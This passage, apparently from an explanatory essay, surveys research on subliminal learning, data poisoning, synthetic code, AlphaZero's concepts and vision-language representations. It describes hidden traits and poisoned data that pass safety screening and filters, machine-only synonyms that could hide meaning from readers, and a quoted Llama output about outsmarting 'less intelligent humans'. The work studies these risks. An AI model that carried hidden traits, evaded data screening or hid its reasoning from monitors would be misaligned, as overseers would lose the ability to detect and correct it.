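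This also helps explain why some traits don't spread. Of the 16 animals they tested on Qwen, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had a vector that couldn't change the model's stated favourite, and none of the four transferred. But a single vector doesn't fully explain transfer. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find for counting letters reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the best student. The vector got nothing right on counts higher than those in its training data, while the student got 11% right.

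Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) interpreted the effect more sceptically in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, and its "rank" limits how complicated the add-on can be. The researchers found that the effect appeared at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when the prompt included the standard opening instruction from its training, and 13% when it didn't.

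In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with a suitable learning rate for each rank. This time, the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. The effect therefore isn't limited to low-rank fine-tuning, and more data from the same teacher makes it stronger.

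### Transfer between different models

If the signal depended entirely on shared weights, training on data from another company's model would not transmit it. The evidence mostly supports this for lists of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most direct test in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models that differ in known ways. They counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and measured how much those students' preferences had risen.

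| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak. Some of it may occur through fairly simple statistics. Tang and colleagues generated new number lists that preserved only how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

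Biases pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. In an experiment called phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues had a biased teacher model answer everyday instructions, then used rules and an AI judge to remove answers that hinted at the bias. Student models from other families still acquired the bias. But Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in the surviving answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. The signals that pass easily between unrelated models may therefore be mostly meaning that the filter missed.

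In a letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. This pairing of models is close to one that occurs in practice, because NVIDIA used Qwen models to rewrite much of its pretraining text. The experiment tested only one skill and one fine-tuning dataset.

### Rewording and other defences

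Whether rewording the data works as a remedy depends on which model rewords it. Gisler and colleagues used a teacher model with a preference for one animal to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. An AI judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were small, and the one for owls was not statistically significant.

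The content of the sentences made little difference. When the dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A model's paraphrase can evidently keep the meaning of the human original and still pass on the model's own preferences.

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded the prompts instead of the answers, and student models often acquired the trait anyway. Neither study had an unrelated model reword the teacher's answers. The theorem suggests that this would help, because the new wording would carry the second model's accidental patterns instead of the teacher's.

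Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a penalty on the KL divergence between the student's outputs and those of the original model, which was strong early in training and then faded to zero. With number lists, the average rise in the target animal's probability fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. With mathematical reasoning, it fell from 3.3 to 0.9, and students kept nearly all of their improvement at mathematics. There is no general method yet. Kitkana and Arora tried the same penalty on their digit classifier, where it barely helped, lowering accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues found that several other ways of holding a student close to its original weights made transfer stronger.

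### What the data say and what they teach

A reader's understanding of human-written text is a fair guide to what a model will learn from it. People also have habits they don't notice, but those habits didn't come from a small change to the student's own weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the student to pick them up. The guide is still imperfect. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in conversation, which someone reading the code might not predict.

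This guide is much less reliable when the data come from a model closely related to the student. Human meanings can still pass from model to model, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue, since the students in these experiments still use ordinary English. But other traits can pass along with those meanings. Two datasets can look equally harmless to every reader yet train models with different preferences, and readers could distinguish them only with a record of which model wrote each one.

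The effect can occur without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on uniformly random numbers and changed their stated favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training signal. The best numbers to leave out varied between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe, so the effect of a given list depends on the model trained on it.

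The effect of a training example can also depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that harmful examples with little effect alone could create a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

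The resulting model can still be understood. A tester can discover a student model's preference for owls by asking about it. Traits that appear only under certain conditions are harder to catch. For example, a tester who never used a female name would miss the French habit that such names trigger. Examining the model's internals could help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait without seeing the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA add-on with directions for words in the original model. Tools can sometimes find the signal in the data as well. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), researchers have identified the subsets of otherwise harmless datasets that transmit a trait.

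The risk also depends on the stage of training. A new model usually starts pretraining from random weights, so it shares no starting point with the model that wrote its synthetic text, and the two models often come from different companies. But in post-training, developers often train a model on its own answers or those of another model with the same base. The hidden signal can pass to a student even without text from a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs acquired a trait from the scores a judge model gave them, but the transfer was undetectable when the judge came from a different base model.

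In NVIDIA's last step for Nemotron 3 Ultra, specialised models guide the main model token by token. Tang and colleagues also tested a similar setting, in which the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference spread to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of the signal lay in the probabilities of the animal names themselves, which never appear in the text that a person would check. Dubiński and colleagues caution that nobody has established how much of this happens in production, where datasets are larger and more varied.

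## Code, games and other data judged by a program

A program can judge some kinds of training data without anyone reading them. Tests show whether code works, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Developers can therefore produce a lot of reliable data cheaply, but these checks don't measure whether a person could follow the result. The amount that humans contribute also varies widely. Code usually contains English words that programmers chose to help each other understand it, while a chess system can learn from the rules alone.

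### The part of code written for people

Programmers write code for computers to run and for other programmers to read. Both versions of this invented function work out a library fine:

```python
def late_fee(days_overdue, daily_rate, book_price):
    # never charge more than a new copy costs
    return min(days_overdue * daily_rate, book_price)

def f(a, b, c):
    return min(a * b, c)
```

A computer gets the same result from either version, but a reader can tell only from the first that the function is about overdue books and why the fine has a limit.

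Researchers can therefore remove much of the human part of a program without changing what it does. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in two collections of Python code and asked four models to summarise the programs. ClassEval resembles ordinary software, while LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, on a scale that runs up to 100:

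| Model | ClassEval, original names | ClassEval, names replaced | LiveCodeBench, original names | LiveCodeBench, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the ClassEval programs plays Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. Without them, it described line by line how the code changes a grid and never mentioned a game. Losing the names made much less difference for contest solutions, probably because their original variable names are typically only about two characters long and their algorithms are recognisable from their structure.

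The models had evidently relied largely on the names in ordinary software to connect it to human purposes. People would presumably struggle with the renamed programs too, but Le and colleagues tested only models.

They also asked the models to predict what programs would output, which depends only on structure. Accuracy usually fell here too when the names were changed. On contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick was right 80.2% of the time with the original names, 65.3% with placeholders such as "var1", and 56.4% with long strings of nearly identical characters. The last figure may overstate how much the meaning of names matters, because such strings are hard to tell apart. Names that suggested the wrong behaviour lowered accuracy less, to 75.5%.

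Familiar names had apparently helped Llama recall answers it had seen before, which accounts for some of the drop. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, Llama still gave the old output for nine contest programs, but for only three when the names were misleading. So a model may depend on names without understanding them as a programmer would. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may rely on names less.

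Names can also mislead people who read a model's code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to reconstruct deliberately scrambled code. The model kept names that were plausible but wrong, so the reconstructed code could look clear while giving a reader the wrong idea of what it does.

### What a checker selects for

A typical method for producing synthetic code or mathematics has four steps:

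1. A model writes a problem, often from a topic or an existing example.
2. A model writes several attempts at it.
3. A program runs each attempt against tests or, for a formal proof, checks that every step follows from the rules.
4. The developer trains a model on the attempts that pass, or uses the results as rewards in RLVR.

The third step selects for correctness. Both versions of the library function would pass the same tests, and a proof checker ignores comments just as Python does.

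The filter can still change how readable the data are, if readable attempts pass more or less often than unreadable ones:

odds of a readable attempt after filtering = odds before × (pass rate of readable attempts ÷ pass rate of unreadable attempts)

Suppose 90% of a model's attempts are readable, and the checking program passes half of the readable attempts and three quarters of the unreadable ones. About 86% of the attempts that pass are then readable. If the model learns to write attempts in those proportions and the developer repeats the process, about 14% are readable after ten rounds. If the pass rates were swapped, the same program would make the data more readable. The outcome depends on whether writing clearly helps a model get the right answer, which could differ between tasks.

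### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both invents the problems and solves them, and Python is the only judge. Every task involves a program p, an input i and the resulting output o = p(i). The model has to supply whichever part is missing:

- *Deduction.* Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- *Abduction.* Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
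- *Induction.* Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

For deduction and abduction, the model first acts as a proposer, looking at some earlier tasks and writing a new program with an input. Python runs the program, and the system discards it if it fails, uses forbidden packages or gives different results on two runs. For induction, the proposer takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. The same model then acts as the solver, and Python checks its answers. Zhao and colleagues started the process with just one example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

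The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but the reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A task solved one time in four earns the proposer 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted answer. The format requires the solver to mark where its reasoning ends and its answer begins, but the reward does not depend on whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

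The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the method trained it only on code. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points overall, and one with 14 billion gained about 13. Llama 3.1 8B, which started from a much lower score, gained 3.2.

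"Zero" refers only to this stage of training. All of these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so they already had a natural language prior. For instance, they often wrote step-by-step plans in comments, although Python ignores comments. When Zhao and colleagues removed comments and built-in descriptions from the proposed programs to make the tasks harder, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had carried hints from the proposer to the solver, and that some tasks were impossible without those hints.

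Comments can therefore persist in a loop that never rewards them directly, if they help the model reach correct answers. But only the same model has to use them, so nothing in the loop would correct a gradual change in what the words mean.

The reasoning that Zhao and colleagues print is in ordinary English, though they did not measure readability. In one passage, the Llama model wrote of a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they could notice because the wording was so plain. They also tried rewarding the proposer for more complicated programs, but this did not help much. If a developer found that such a reward did help, they would have a reason to train models on code that is harder to read.

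### Chess without human games

A system can learn to play a board game without any human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it was given no knowledge of the game except the rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

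AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search selected and the results of the games. AlphaZero writes no reasoning, so it can only test whether a network's internals are readable.

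McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). For each position in a set drawn from 100,000 human games, they calculated 116 concepts of their own and the components of Stockfish's evaluation. The concepts ranged from whether a player still has both bishops to how safe the king is. They trained linear probes to predict each concept from the network's activations, at every layer and at many points in training. They also trained probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, because some concepts are easy to calculate from the board itself.

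Many concepts were hard to predict from either baseline. The probes for these concepts improved rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and accuracy typically rose through the first half of the network before levelling off. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in pieces alone. The weights settled close to the values that players commonly use, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

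AlphaZero shows that a network can acquire concepts that match human ones without human text or records of human games. This supports the view that similar problems lead to similar concepts. But people supplied the problem here, since AlphaZero learned the concept of a pawn from a game whose rules people had invented and its developers had given it. It is much less clear what game would teach a system the concept of a promise.

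Even in chess, AlphaZero did not learn the way people had. For centuries nearly all recorded games opened with the king's pawn, and players only gradually tried other first moves. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then came to favour fewer of them. Separate training runs also favoured different moves. In one famous opening, one run gave a particular defence a probability of 93% and another gave it 6%. As AlphaZero became stronger, the measure of threats used by the chess engine Stockfish became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns that an automatic method found in the later layers.

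Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people do not have. They represented a concept as a vector v in the activations. For a given position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones that it rejected, and looked for the simplest vector that satisfied

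v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and rejected continuations. Whatever v represents must be at least as strong throughout the better line. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each vector's concept from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did.

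Finally, they tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
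| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from the grandmasters learning to expect counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe the study as a proof of concept.

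In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move slightly exposed the black king, so White could profitably sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost.

Every element of this plan is familiar to chess players, but the combination surprised a world champion. Schut and colleagues could describe the underlying concept only loosely, so they taught it through examples. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some machine concepts, but safety monitoring can't depend on having a world-class expert to interpret each one.

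### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where pawns protect a knight. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15; guessing would be about 50% accurate. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

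A lack of human data is an unlikely cause. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained this model on positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a website where people play chess. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. Stockfish's evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. The transformer therefore had considerably more human input than AlphaZero.

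Human concepts seem to last longer in AlphaZero, though. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, used strategic concepts from the same collection of positions. In AlphaZero's last layers, the concept vectors ordered 90% to 92% of test cases correctly. The networks and procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but human concepts evidently don't have to fade in a strong player.

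A high probe score does not show that the network uses the concept. Lomasov and colleagues report no scores for the raw board or an untrained network, so probes on the early layers may score well partly because those layers are close to the input. The network's input also includes the move under consideration, so a probe could detect a concept such as "advancing the pawns on the king's side" from the move itself.

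A low score is just as hard to interpret. Two of the three probing methods read the activations at only one of 79 token positions, so they may have missed information at the others. The third read all of them but was less accurate throughout. The network may also have used the human concept in earlier layers and then discarded it, since its last layers have to produce an estimate of the chance of winning. In that case, a low score would not mean that the network reasons with concepts alien to humans.

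Changing a network's activations is a better test of whether it uses a concept. In the earlier version of their study, Schut and colleagues strengthened a concept's vector inside AlphaZero, and its moves became more typical of that concept. Lomasov and colleagues report no such test.

The researchers tested their probes on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The most accurate method's scores fell by between 4 and 11 points, which the researchers take as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were trained on standard chess, so they may account for some of the drop.

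Chess therefore gives some support to both sides, since human concepts can appear without human data, but a strong chess program can also use ideas that people had not thought of. The decline in the transformer's probe scores is weaker evidence of such ideas than the grandmasters' difficulty with AlphaZero's puzzles.

### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Schut and colleagues remark that a truly new concept may need a new term. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried adding new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model. They left the model's existing weights unchanged and trained only the numbers that represent each new word. In each of the 2,100 training examples, the question ended by asking for the kind of answer the new word names, and the answer showed the intended quality, such as flattery or brevity.

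They then asked the model to explain the word. To test an explanation, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. Longer explanations closed 83%, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%. Some explanations did much worse. A word that made the model overuse "like" worked fully, but the model's explanation of it closed only 32% of the gap.

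An explanation can also work for a model and still mislead a person. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence". Hewitt and colleagues assumed this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". Gemma and Gemini both write ordinary English, so fluent English doesn't guarantee that a model uses every word as people do. Someone who found "lack" in a model's reasoning probably wouldn't read it as "keep this short".

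The researchers had chosen most of these concepts themselves, so the experiments mainly show that a model can explain something people already understand. One less familiar concept was answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. A new word could control this quality, but examples in the prompt generally could not. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, argues that existing human languages are not rich enough to describe what models learn, but adds that nobody yet knows when a model's explanations of new words will be good. AlphaZero's concepts would be harder still, because AlphaZero has no language to explain them in. A language model would first have to learn the new word from chess positions, which Hewitt and colleagues did not try.

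## Images, video, sensor readings and simulation

AlphaZero learned from a game that people had invented, whereas photographs, video and sensor readings record the world itself. Developers can add such data to a language model's training, in which case the model still learns from text and answers in words, or they can train a model on such data alone.

### How pictures enter a model

A transformer takes a sequence of vectors, so software first has to turn a picture into such a sequence. It usually cuts the picture into square patches. An image 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network then converts the pixels in each patch into a vector. For video, the software cuts up frames, or short stacks of frames, in the same way. Some models also round each vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list, which turns the picture into tokens that a model can generate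 the same way it generates words.

Developers train these networks in several ways:

- *With labels or captions.* OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images from the web with the text that came with them.
- *By filling in missing parts.* A model called VideoMAE sees some of the patches in a clip and reconstructs the rest.
- *By predicting the next state.* Given what a camera sees now and what a robot is about to do, a "world model" predicts what happens next.

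Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model from 2025, follows a design made popular by an earlier model, LLaVA. A vision network turns the image into vectors, and a small connecting network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and word vectors together and answers in text. LLaVA's connecting network had only two layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites the success of such simple connections as evidence that vision and language models already represent the world in similar ways.

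Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, shows how a model can plan without language. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict vectors that represent the hidden parts of a clip, rather than the pixels themselves. Meta then used less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to train a version that predicts the next state from the current one and the arm's movement. A robot can plan with this version by comparing the predicted results of possible movements with a picture of the goal.

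People contribute very different amounts to such data. Someone who posts a captioned photograph has chosen a subject, photographed it and described it in words. The owner of a dashboard camera decides only where to mount it, and the camera mostly records things nobody would have thought to photograph. If the people who write a simulation leave out how wet cardboard tears, a robot won't encounter it while training there. Internet video is closer to the photographs, because people filmed most of it for others to watch.

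### Whether pictures and text lead to the same concepts

If the Platonic representation hypothesis is right and models are converging on one shared representation, this human contribution should matter little in the long run. Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model converted each image into a vector, and a language model that had never seen an image converted each caption. For every image, they found the ten other images closest to it in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched:

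score = average over all items i of |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

V(i) and T(i) are the two sets of neighbours, and k is the size of each, here 10. The score is 1 if the neighbours always match. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, so the two kinds of model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

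Their explanation for the convergence starts from an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Some training methods lead a network to give two observations a and b similar vectors if they occur together more often than chance:

f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

In this idealised world, two events occur together equally often whether they are recorded as images or as sentences, so networks trained on either learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found that how often colours occur together in photographs, and how often colour words occur together in text, both gave roughly the layout of human colour perception. The argument fails where one kind of data contains something the other lacks. Huh and colleagues mention the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which words may not convey, and the sentence "I believe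 in the freedom of speech", which no image conveys.

Two studies from 2026 reduced the claim considerably. In the first, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when nothing is shared. Wider networks have longer vectors, which raises the chance similarity on many measures. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper network has more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recalculating the score 200 times. If τ is a score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the corrected score is

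(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the vectors mostly lost their upward trend. For one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. So the vectors of better language models increasingly matched those of vision models in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. The larger VideoMAE models showed the same pattern.

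In the second study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs but looked for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items. With millions of pictures, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

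Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%. When Koepke and colleagues also counted the nearest 1% in the large collections, agreement was stable. The two studies' results therefore differ mostly because they define "local" differently. Both results are consistent with models that share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

Short captions could explain some of the difference, since a caption that says "a car" doesn't give a language model the information to match it with a car in the same pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Agreement improved with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, agreement reached only 51% to 58% of the level between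 good vision models. When they compared newer language models using tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with the vision model levelled off instead of continuing the earlier trend.

The result also depends on which images and training methods researchers choose. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that selecting images on which vision models agree or disagree with one another changes how well those models match language models. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), what independently trained networks reliably share depends on the training procedure and objective.

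Philosophers have objected to the interpretation as well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but points out that reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an old puzzle about meaning. A state that occurs whenever there is a horse, and also whenever there is a cow in poor light, could mean "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Correlations alone can't determine which it means, and the similarity scores are built from correlations. To find out what a network's concept means, a researcher has to look at how the network uses it.

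For the grounding argument, the main weakness of these tests is that they used pictures people had mostly chosen to take and publish, together with descriptions. Vision and language models might agree on broad categories because both learned about the same world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, or because people photograph and write about the same things. Raw sensor data would better distinguish these explanations. Huh and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not yet seen the same convergence in robotics.

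### Comparisons with human judgements

Two models can agree with each other but not with people. Psychologists often study human concepts by showing someone three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Most people would pick the spaniel from a hammer, a spoon and a spaniel, but they would disagree about a hammer, a spoon and a saucepan. Because people disagree, no model can match every answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports a highest possible accuracy of about 67% on one large set of human answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

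Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models and multimodal models, covering 1,854 objects. They used these choices to calculate 66 numbers for each object, so that objects the models treat as similar have similar numbers. People could interpret what the numbers measured, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's than the language-only models' choices were.

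These 66 numbers summarise the models' choices rather than their activations. The forum post's objection to the grounding argument applies here too, since a model could predict people's answers without using human concepts itself. The study is therefore better evidence that models can predict how people sort objects than that the models' internals are readable.

Language models can learn much of how people represent concepts from text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text formed representations of concepts that predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by 829 people and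 other human data. Models without sensory training matched people on qualities such as emotion, but did worse on how things look, feel or move.

Images seem to help with these qualities. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained on images. GPT-4 was closer to people on the sensory and motor ratings, and its advantage was associated with visual learning. It also did better on touch and on how easily a word brings an image to mind. The two models differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from images. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that a multimodal model's concept of a lemon is closer to ours than a text-only model's is.

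### What researchers find inside vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger vision models, which have more room to keep concepts apart, have clearer internals. They used nine models with 7 to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Participants looked at pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and pictures that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new pictures activated the unit more.

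With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. People understood the units less well than the 80% suggests, because the two new pictures were the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones, accuracy dropped sharply.

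The test also had a flaw. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with ones that activated the unit moderately and should have been useless to participants. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could still use the pictures that barely activated the unit to rule out one of the answers. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models.

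Colin and colleagues replaced single units with features from a sparse autoencoder, and replaced the choice between two pictures with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and a language tool measured how similar different people's descriptions were. After quality checks, 377 participants had given about 13,400 responses:

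| Model | Learned from | Locating the feature (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

In this small group, the models that learned from captions did not have more readable features than those that learned from images alone, contrary to the simplest version of the grounding argument. The models trained on category labels had the most readable features, perhaps because a label such as "mud turtle" directly marks which pictures people group together. The comparison may also favour these models, since Colin and colleagues took the pictures from ImageNet and selected features by their importance for ImageNet's categories.

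A model's performance on visual tasks did not predict how readable its features were. Features were easier to understand when they responded to a small area, such as a wheel, than when they responded to a whole scene. Models whose broad categories resembled human ones also had more readable features, but matching people on fine distinctions made no clear difference. These patterns come from only six models, so they are suggestive at best. DINOv3, whose training encouraged features that respond to small areas, did better than DINOv2 on both tasks. A developer may therefore be able to make a vision model more readable without adding any text.

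Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they located least accurately. A researcher who finds most of a vision model's features easy to name could likewise be overestimating how well they understand them.

### A model trained on DNA

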